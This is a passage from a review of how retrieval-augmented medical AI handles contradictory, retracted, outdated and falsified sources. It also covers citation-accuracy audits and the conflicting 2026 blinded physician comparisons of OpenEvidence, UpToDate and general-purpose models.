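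Research papers also contradict each other, often because newer work overturns older findings. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five open models answered standard questions about medicines sold in Australia, using PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025 as sources. When the researchers replaced the most relevant abstracts with the most contradictory ones, the word overlap between the models' answers and the official patient leaflets fell by 18.2% on average.

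That figure overstates the effect of contradiction. The scores reported for the five models imply a fall of about 13%. Most of that fall also appeared with the least contradictory abstracts, which were less relevant too. Switching from the least to the most contradictory abstracts lowered the scores by only about 4%. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether advice is correct, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the *HealthContradict* results.

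### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for serious error or misconduct, but the text remains online and looks much the same. A model trained before a retraction has no record of it, and models often fail to recognise older retractions too. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models without web access on 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models wrongly described between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. When the models received only titles and abstracts, there were just 28 false alarms among 34,070 valid papers.

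Products that search the literature could check whether a paper has been retracted, but many don't do so reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for 8 papers. Three tools designed for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. SciSpace included retracted papers without a warning in its overviews of 8 of the 15 topics, compared with 3 for ChatGPT 5.

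Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on their own databases and that these aren't updated often enough. They separately assessed OpenEvidence, a search product for clinicians, on some of the papers. It did well on overviews but was poor at identifying retractions. The grading was strict, since an answer that called a retracted paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong.

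A tool that is better at finding specific papers can repeat more retracted work. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test with questions about 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek may have a low count only because it rarely found the papers.

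Retracted papers are one of the easier problems to fix. PubMed labels them, so an E-utilities search can exclude them by adding `NOT retracted publication[pt]`. A system with a stored corpus has to repeat the check regularly. In September 2026, for example, the journal *Cureus* retracted a review of small language models for health-care agents. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), 25 of the review's 35 included studies did not correspond to any identifiable publication. A corpus copied in August and not rechecked would still contain the review with no retraction label.

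Automatically excluding retracted papers can remove findings that still hold. One of the 15 papers in the test above was a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet. Its authors reanalysed the data and republished the trial with a similar conclusion.

### Superseded guidelines

An outdated guideline is harder to detect than a retracted paper because it was once correct and may carry no notice that it has been replaced. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* points out that a model can support outdated advice with evidence that was valid when the advice was current, which makes the error more convincing. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that using an outdated source can be worse than using no source.

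A search may also return both editions, the situation that Zeng and colleagues tested. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, rarely ignored the update completely. It kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, but fully applied the new recommendation in only 58.5%. The kind of change mattered:

- When the new guideline added a recommendation, 3.0% of answers kept outdated content.
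- When it changed the strength or certainty of existing advice, 10.7% did.
- When it replaced one recommendation with another, the model recognized the change 94.5% of the time but applied it fully only 41.1% of the time.

Answers that apply a revision incompletely can be dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 144 such answers and judged 61 clinically incorrect. Instructing Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but didn't significantly increase the share of revisions it applied fully. Removing the old edition before the model answers is safer than relying on the model to disregard it.

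Keeping a corpus current takes constant work, even for specialists. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on current Australian clinical policy, had an answer key on rheumatic fever that was out of date before the first run. Its developers' check for outdated keys missed the error, but 19 of the 28 models gave answers that matched the current guideline.

### Answers newer than the model's training

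Retrieval helps most when the model can't have learned the answer. Wu and colleagues included questions about news stories from March 2024, such as the number of points a player scored in a match. The six models answered between 6% and 11% of these questions correctly without sources, and between 91% and 97% with the correct article. GPT-4o gained 88 percentage points on these questions but only 29 on drug doses, where it was already right more than half the time without sources.

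Models also do worse on recent material in newer medical tests. In *LiveClin* (2026), which uses recently published case reports, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its knowledge cut-off and nearly 10 points less on later ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases published after their cut-off than on the full set, by at most 4 points. Some of these drops may occur because the models saw the older cases in training. Retrieval can supply missing knowledge, but it wouldn't remove that advantage.

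Bergamaschi and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on current models. Web search raised the accuracy of Gemini models by an average of 0.8 percentage points on their general set of clinical cases. On cases about recently changed guidance, web search raised accuracy by 4.6 points, while providing the updated summary raised it by 15.0 points.

Changed guidance is a milder test than a newly approved drug. The Gemini models followed most of the new recommendations without any sources, probably because many revisions alter only one detail or follow trials that were already public. If a drug was approved after a model was trained, the training data may not include its approved dose. The gain from retrieving the label should then be closer to the gain on news stories, provided the search finds the label. Researchers have rarely tested this directly with new drugs.

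Models can also derive new recommendations from the underlying research. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that assesses evidence and drafts guideline recommendations. Its developers tested it on six datasets from NICE guidelines published between April 2025 and March 2026, after the model's training. Experts found that all its recommendations matched NICE's in direction. This is a fairly weak test, since a recommendation can favour the right drug and still give the wrong dose or patient group.

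### Falsified documents and defences

In 2024, scientists posted research online about bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to computer use. They had invented the disease, the listed authors and the funding, which was credited to the "University of Fellowship of the Ring", according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*. Chatbots described the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* recounts that three researchers then cited the fake work in a peer-reviewed paper, which the journal later retracted. Before the retraction, a system that searched for confirmation of the disease could have found it in a real journal.

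*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models with mixtures of helpful and harmful health documents. Both the quality of each document and the mixture retrieved affected the answers, and helpful documents often made answers more accurate than they were without retrieval. Models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than false claims about other health topics, possibly because their training data included so much material about pandemic misinformation. The paper concludes that developers need to filter out harmful documents during the search because improving the model alone isn't enough.

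In *MedMisBench*, warning models in the prompt that added medical context might be false or outdated reduced the share of right answers lost by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and verify claims worked much better, reducing the share of right answers lost on a set of very difficult questions from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7%, so this defence depends on the model's ability to evaluate the evidence it finds.

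Vetting the corpus is the most direct defence. A system that searches only guidelines and drug labels from named bodies would not have retrieved the bixonimania papers, but it would also miss any rare disease described only in case reports. The date and status labels that keep out superseded guidelines can also exclude retracted papers.

Comparing several sources helps if they are independent. If three sources are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o adopted a false answer over its own correct one 58% of the time, and adding four more documents reduced this to 38%. But the extra text also made good sources harder to use. When Claude Opus was given a correct page on drug doses, adding the other documents lowered its accuracy from 83% to 72%.

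Ten websites that copy the same error should be counted as one source, and the same may apply to several models trained on similar text. On one billing question in *AusClinBench*, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official rule. A majority vote also favors old advice when a guideline has just changed, because nearly every other document still supports it. Voting cannot resolve a conflict between two correct sources either, such as the US and European labels for apixaban.

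## Audits of whether citations support the answers

Doctors need to see where each part of an answer came from, because a search can return an outdated, retracted or false source. Citation audits test whether the references make this possible. In these audits, systems built to search medical literature rarely invent references, but many of the real references support only part of the statement they accompany.

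### How an audit works

An auditor splits an answer into single statements and matches each one to its citations. For each pair, the auditor judges whether the source exists, is relevant and supports the statement. Answers can contain dozens of statements, so most large audits use a language model to judge the pairs and have experts check a sample.

Suppose a French doctor asks about apixaban for the man with atrial fibrillation and gets four statements with five citations:

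| Statement | Cited source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| He should take 2.5 mg twice daily | European label | Supports |
| | US label | Contradicts (5 mg) |
| He should avoid itraconazole | European label | Supports |
| | Trial of itraconazole for nail infections | Irrelevant |
| The lower dose carries less risk of bleeding and stroke | Study by Xu and colleagues | Supports in part (no difference in stroke) |
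| His kidney function needs regular checks | None | No support |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement, and citation recall is the share of statements with at least one supporting citation:

precision = 2 ÷ 5 = 40%

recall = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

Counting partial support raises precision to 60% and recall to 75%, so audits with different rules can report very different numbers for the same answer. A developer can raise recall by citing more papers for every statement, but this usually lowers precision. An answer can also score 100% on both measures when it accurately cites a guideline that has since been replaced.

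*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, describes a competition in which systems answered 30 health questions from the public, citing PubMed abstracts, and experts judged the precision and recall of the citations. Across 17 systems, precision ranged from 23% to 92% and recall from 31% to 88%. The system with the lowest precision still gave acceptable answers to 93% of the questions, so acceptable answers can come with bad citations. The systems with the highest and lowest precision both used small, 8-billion-parameter Llama models, which suggests that much of the difference came from the search and the prompt.

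The results also depend on the judge. Llama 3.3 graded the same systems and often gave them higher scores than the experts did. It judged that 77% of one system's citations supported their statements, while the experts put the figure at 29%.

### SourceCheckup

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford built SourceCheckup, an automated audit published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an early stage of it. They generated 1,200 questions based on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five models answered the questions, and GPT-4 checked whether the source supported the statement in more than 40,000 pairs. Physicians reviewed hundreds of the statements, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

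Up to 30% of the statements from the best system, GPT-4 with web search, were not supported by its cited sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Google's Gemini Pro did worst, with about 10% of its answers fully supported. The test was fairly lenient, because a statement counted as supported if any source in the same answer supported it.

About half of the answers from GPT-4 with web search were fully supported. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain answers. Questions from the Reddit forum had the lowest share of fully supported answers, at 30%. Doctors' questions may therefore get better citations than patients' questions.

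The published version covered seven models. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of their responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of its statements unsupported. All these models are now old, but later audits have found similar problems.

### Invented references

Whether a model invents references depends heavily on whether it can search. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) turned search off and asked three models for papers on intensive care of the brain. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked for references on orthopaedic guidelines and let ChatGPT decide whether to search. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*,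 Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked every citation OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts.

| System | Search | References | Invented | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Off | 100 | 50% | Seifi and Seyfi |
| GPT-5.3 | Off | 100 | 27% | Seifi and Seyfi |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 100 | 8% | Seifi and Seyfi |
| ChatGPT-5 | Available, use not recorded | 2,736 | 7% | Bernstein and colleagues |
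| OpenEvidence | Built in | 4,979 | None confirmed | Lotan and colleagues |

The questions differed, so small gaps between these rates mean little. Bernstein and colleagues also counted papers missing from PubMed as invented, and some of those may exist. But *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* reports a similar result for OpenEvidence in a smaller test. Reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations, while 15% of ChatGPT-4o's and 33% of DeepSeek's were invented.

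Invented references often contain pieces of real ones. Bernstein and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 sometimes merged the titles of similarly named studies or gave a PubMed number that was wrong by a digit or two. Only 49% of its references were correct in every detail.

A working link is weak evidence that a reference is genuine. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o gave 33 DOIs for papers it had invented, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cite PubMed IDs from memory. Every ID belonged to a real article, but 96% of GPT-4o's citations and 86% of GPT-5's didn't support the claim.

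### Real references that don't support the claim

When the same two models gave full references instead of numbers, 43% to 56% of the real papers they cited did not support the claim. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o. In one case, it cited an article about imaging in keyhole surgery to support a claim about skin moisturizers. The judge, a small model that Jin and colleagues had trained for the purpose, read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed support that appeared only in the full text.

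Searching reduces the number of completely irrelevant citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 real citations from three open models working as agents on unsolved research questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37% of cases, supported part of it in 47%, and was the wrong paper in 16%. With Claude Opus as a second judge, the share of wrong papers was 11%.

In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) gave four models PubMed abstracts retrieved through the E-utilities and checked their citations sentence by sentence. Only 27% to 41% of the citations supported their sentences. When the models were given the correct documents, their answers improved but their citations improved little, so better search alone won't fix the problem. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o often cited passages that lacked the essential information.

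A citation that supports only part of a claim is harder to notice than an irrelevant one. *Verifiable by Construction* tested 14 models on 222 questions about four US guidelines, and required an exact quotation after each claim. Claude Opus 5 advised that a pregnant patient take low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quoted passage recommended the aspirin but didn't mention when to start. A doctor who glanced at the passage would see the right drug, dose and purpose, and could easily assume that it covered the timing too.

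Outright contradiction is rarer, at 1% to 7% of citations in the competition described by Gupta and colleagues. In one example from SourceCheckup, GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the study it cited had concluded that this assumption lacked support.

People make such mistakes too. Jin and colleagues ran their checker on about 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting the guideline's statement. Reviewers confirmed 32 of 100 flagged cases. If that sample is typical, at least 1% to 2% of the citations contradict the statements they are meant to support. One guideline cited a trial as evidence that exercise before knee replacement improves physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial had found no lasting benefit. A language model can repeat an error like this even when it cites the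 guideline accurately.

There is much less evidence on whether clinical AI tools cite papers that support their claims. Lotan and colleagues didn't test this for OpenEvidence. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that OpenEvidence summarized some of its sources inaccurately when asked about drug treatment, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a group of health librarians. The notice doesn't give an error rate.

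### The right source for the wrong patient

A cited source can also be sound but apply to a different patient or treatment from the one in question. In SourceCheckup, a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and need less energy. *Verifiable by Construction* counts a related error, in which a model extends advice for one group, such as people with diabetes, to all patients. Each model made this error in only 3 to 12 claims.

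These counts probably understate the problem, because audits compare the source with the statement but not with the patient's situation. An accurate quotation of the NICE recommendation on clot-dissolving treatment would pass even if the patient's symptoms had lasted too long for it to apply. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore treats whether a source suits the user's situation as a separate question from whether it exists and supports the claim. An auditor needs details of the patient to judge whether the source is suitable.

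### Whether readers check

Citations work as a safeguard only if clinicians open the sources. Many people argue that citations make AI answers safe because clinicians can verify them. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* advises physicians to prefer tools that cite sources and makes them responsible for vetting those sources. Under US rules on medical software, it also matters whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation.

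Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded how often 303 members of the public checked the citations in ChatGPT's answers to their own questions. Answers had zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others came from other participants' questions. Participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. The study counted moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, as a check, so even fewer people may have read a source.

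Even random citations raised people's trust in an answer, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, since people who already doubted the answer may be more likely to check.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger randomized experiment with 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links increased participants' trust in AI search results by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. These invalid links may have looked more plausible than Ding and colleagues' random ones, which could explain why only the random ones lowered trust somewhat.

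Neither experiment tested clinicians. They can judge a source better than most of the public and are accountable for the decision, so they may check citations more often, but they have little time. In the audit by Lotan and colleagues, OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 citations per prompt, which would take more than half an hour to check at one minute each. The junior clinicians in the Singapore prostate study spent 28 seconds on each case, even with reference material.

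Professional authors don't always check their references either, and journals don't always catch the invented ones. An audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*. Only about one in 900 of the papers screened contained an invented reference, but the rate has grown more than 12-fold since 2023.

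On this evidence, doctors can use citations to check an answer, but a cited answer may still be unsafe. Citations can even add to the danger if they lead doctors to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have doubted.

### Making citations easier to check

One remedy is to show the exact sentence that supports each claim, so the doctor doesn't have to search a long guideline. *Verifiable by Construction* shows that most current models can copy text accurately but often choose too little of it:

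| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotation | Claims supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For the last column, another model searched the guideline sections that the first model had read for the missing evidence. It usually found the evidence, so most of the unsupported details were in the guideline and not invented. A developer could run this search before showing the answer. Telling the models to quote support for every point of a claim also helped most of them, but didn't eliminate the problem. The test conditions were favourable, since each question had an answer in the guidelines.

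*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* also proposes using software to check each statement and correct or remove those that fail. The checker by Jin and colleagues has only 3 billion parameters, so a hospital could run it cheaply on every answer. It matched human labels about 73% of the time across five test sets, roughly the same as GPT-5. Many of the mismatches were debatable, but a checker this unreliable is better for flagging suspicious citations than for approving answers.

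Doctors would benefit more from seeing evidence against a claim than from another paper supporting it, but current systems are bad at finding such evidence. When Gupta and colleagues asked systems for papers that contradicted given statements, the best system's precision was about 8%.

Answers can also include grades for the evidence they cite. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends assessing each source's study design, date, population and issuing body. In the apixaban example, the answer would label the bleeding study as an observational study, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

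## Blinded comparisons of clinical search products and general-purpose models

A doctor who wants answers with sources can use a clinical AI tool, such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, or a general-purpose model with web search. In June 2026, two research groups had physicians rate answers from both kinds of system without knowing which system had written them. One group found that the general-purpose models gave better answers, and the other found that OpenEvidence did. The groups used different questions, raters and scales, so their results conflict less directly than the headlines suggested.

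### The NYU study

*General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers work at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and some of them also ran the study of distracting sentences.

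An earlier version of the paper, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used older models and only two public benchmarks. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of health conversations with criteria for scoring the model's reply. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the paper, one reviewer objected that no physicians had rated the answers blind, and the journal's editor asked for such a test.

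The researchers then took 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT while caring for patients. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians rating each answer. The researchers also added AI Overview, the summary that appears automatically in Google Search. The HealthBench scores here come from eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*:

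| System | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions, average rating | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 | 19% |

On MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, and the other two general-purpose models also beat both clinical tools. But the researchers collected the clinical tools' benchmark answers between September and November 2025 and the general-purpose models' answers in February 2026. The ratings of answers to clinicians' questions are fairer in this respect, because the researchers collected all those answers in February.

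UpToDate's refusals may explain much of its low rating. Vishwanath and colleagues excluded refusals when they analysed low-scoring answers, which suggests that refusals scored badly. If every refusal got the lowest rating, UpToDate's other answers averaged (3.17 − 0.19 × 1) ÷ 0.81 = 3.7, about the same as Gemini's. The real effect is probably smaller, since a physician might reasonably rate a refusal as safe. When a tool's sources contain no answer, a refusal is better than a guess, although the doctor still has to look elsewhere.

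The physicians often disagreed about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.10 to 0.20, not far above chance. Two physicians' ratings were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but random ratings on a four-point scale would be that close 62.5% of the time. The physicians agreed much more about which systems were best overall, and all 12 rated the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. Each physician rated about 150 answers, or 25 per system, so much of the disagreement about single answers would average out, which makes the ranking more reliable than any individual rating.

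The systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged an answer as harmful or as containing a hallucination, but with only 100 questions, the study could easily have missed a difference. Even a system that gave no harmful answers to 100 questions could have a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 3%.

OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, with an average of 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. Their own error analysis only partly supports this. They sorted 101 comments that physicians had left on low-scoring answers, and a comment could count towards several categories:

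| Problem | OpenEvidence | UpToDate | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete content | 15 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Disorganized or hard to follow | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Missing safety information | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Factual error | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

OpenEvidence made about as many factual errors as GPT-5.2 and Claude, but physicians commented three times as often that it had left out important safety information, which better formatting wouldn't fix. Comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, so these counts are only a rough guide.

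### The study with OpenEvidence's questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. The question set, called Real-POCQi, excludes follow-up questions and requests to write or translate documents. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded each question to remove identifying details.

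In this study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty. On each of five measures, they chose the better answer or called it a tie. Two thirds were assigned to see only the text of the answers, and the rest also saw the citations.

The main result is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A system that wins and loses equally often scores zero. These are the results in percentage points for physicians who saw only the text:

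| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence led on every measure, and none of its five results is likely due to chance. Its lead in accuracy falls from 24.7 points to 9.6 if only "much better" counts as a win. A win for accuracy also doesn't mean the other answer was wrong. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%, and called 40.3% a tie.

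The ratings of sources are harder to interpret. Physicians who saw the answers without citations presumably judged source quality from the guidelines and trials named in the text. Those who saw the citations gave OpenEvidence an even larger lead, 59.3 points for source quality and 59.7 for ease of verification, but the citation style could have revealed which system wrote each answer. The physicians also agreed about ease of verification only slightly more than expected by chance, with a weighted kappa of 9% (0% is chance agreement), compared with 23% to 38% for the other measures.

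Half of the comparisons took about two minutes or less. In that time a specialist can notice a wrong dose or a missing test, but can't check many references. The accuracy ratings therefore mostly reflect what the physicians already knew and how convincing the answers looked. The NYU ratings are also based on physicians' judgement, with no agreed correct answer to each question.

### Objections to the benchmarks

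OpenEvidence responded angrily to the NYU paper, accusing its authors of ignoring data contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions and answers may have been in a model's training data. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) quotes OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, as saying that the company had deliberately kept test answers out of its model's training data.

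This is a good reason to distrust the exact MedQA scores, and the journal's reviewers had raised it too. But contamination can't explain the ratings of the NYU clinicians' questions, which had never been public. OpenEvidence has also cited such tests when the results were good. In summer 2025, according to Kucharski in *Benchmark bickering*, it announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. A few months later, the product scored 89.6% on MedQA in the NYU researchers' test. The questions were different, and the company may have tested another version of its system, but a doctor using the product shouldn't have relied on the announced score.

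The criticism of HealthBench is stronger. OpenAI created it, and OpenAI's model scored almost 9 points higher than any other. According to Kucharski, OpenEvidence gave an example in which its answer lost 20% for leaving out a particular email header. The NYU researchers used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers by majority vote, so each general-purpose model helped grade its own answers.

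Feng and colleagues tested how well such grading matches physicians' judgement by having GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The three models' combined rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians' (average −0.07). This result may not fully carry over to HealthBench, which uses written criteria rather than comparisons between pairs of answers. It is still a good reason to give the NYU physicians' ratings more weight than the HealthBench scores, as Vishwanath and colleagues themselves recommend.

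UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, also objected to the physicians' ratings, calling the sample limited and non-reproducible because the researchers had published only examples of the 100 questions. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers can regrade the answers.

### Conflicts of interest

OpenEvidence also alleged that the NYU researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports the company's claim that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper and apologize. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the researchers stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as the journal and their institution required.

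A hospital building its own clinical model has some stake in how commercial products perform. The blinding limits how much this could have affected the ratings, but the researchers still chose the 100 questions.

OpenEvidence had a much more direct role in the study that it won. According to Palmer, the company asked Feng's group to run another comparison three days after the NYU paper came out, and the results appeared less than two weeks later. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They set their analysis plan in advance, and Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which.

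These safeguards protect against bias in the analysis better than against bias in the choice of questions. A blinded statistician could not tell whether the questions happened to suit OpenEvidence. There is no evidence that the company selected them unfairly, but an independent group could have removed the doubt by drawing the sample itself.

The choice of physicians may also have affected the results. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognized and preferred its style. Its lead in accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity might explain some of the lead but not most of it.

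Access to the products also affects which studies researchers can do. The NYU researchers had to type every question into the clinical tools by hand, because neither tool offered them an API, which would have let software send the questions automatically. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API. Nadler told Palmer that the company would grant API access case by case, and only if it could advise researchers on their methods. The advice could improve badly designed tests, but granting access case by case also lets the company decide which tests are easy to run.

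### Style, length and the choice of questions

Physicians may prefer an answer because it reads well. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that general-purpose models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. If the overall NYU rating is a simple average of the four measures, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the three measures other than clarity, which is closer to the general-purpose models' overall scores of 3.52 to 3.62. Clarity would then account for part of the gap.

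Answer length had a large effect in the other study. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference for accuracy was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. Longer answers may contain more useful facts, but physicians may also mistake length for quality. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its whole lead.

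Vishwanath and colleagues rejected a reviewer's suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, arguing that doctors experience these as part of the product. That is reasonable for choosing a product, but matching would have been better for comparing the systems' medical knowledge.

The studies differ most obviously in where their questions came from. In each study, clinicians had originally put the questions to the same kind of system that won. Clinicians may learn which questions a tool handles well and take the others elsewhere. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. OpenEvidence's developers can also tune their product to the questions they receive every day.

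Oermann told Palmer that NYU clinicians tended to ask short questions and that the questions in Feng's study were far longer. But each of the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print is one sentence or shorter, such as how soon after delivery to repeat a blood sugar test in a woman with prediabetes. So length may not be the main difference between the two sets of questions.

The origin of the questions can't fully explain the conflicting results either, because both groups also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored 25 points lower than GPT-5.2 on it. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence beat the general-purpose models by 14.1 points for accuracy and by 18.8 to 27.6 points on the other measures. The studies used different samples and different versions of most of the systems, but the reversal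 still suggests that the grading method matters at least as much as who asked the questions.

A better comparison would take questions from users of both kinds of system and have the same specialists grade all the answers. Researchers could do part of this now by running Feng's published questions through UpToDate, which that study left out.

### Why neither study isolates retrieval

Both research groups turned on web search for the general-purpose models, although a model with access to search may not use it for every question. The studies therefore compared two kinds of search system, and neither included a baseline without retrieval. Many people nevertheless read the NYU result as evidence against retrieval, because the products built around medical search lost.

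OpenEvidence and UpToDate also don't disclose their base models, so the NYU data can't show whether retrieval made their answers better or worse. OpenEvidence scored 3.24, for example, which would be an improvement if its base model would have scored 3.0 on the same questions without any sources, but a decline if it would have scored 3.5.

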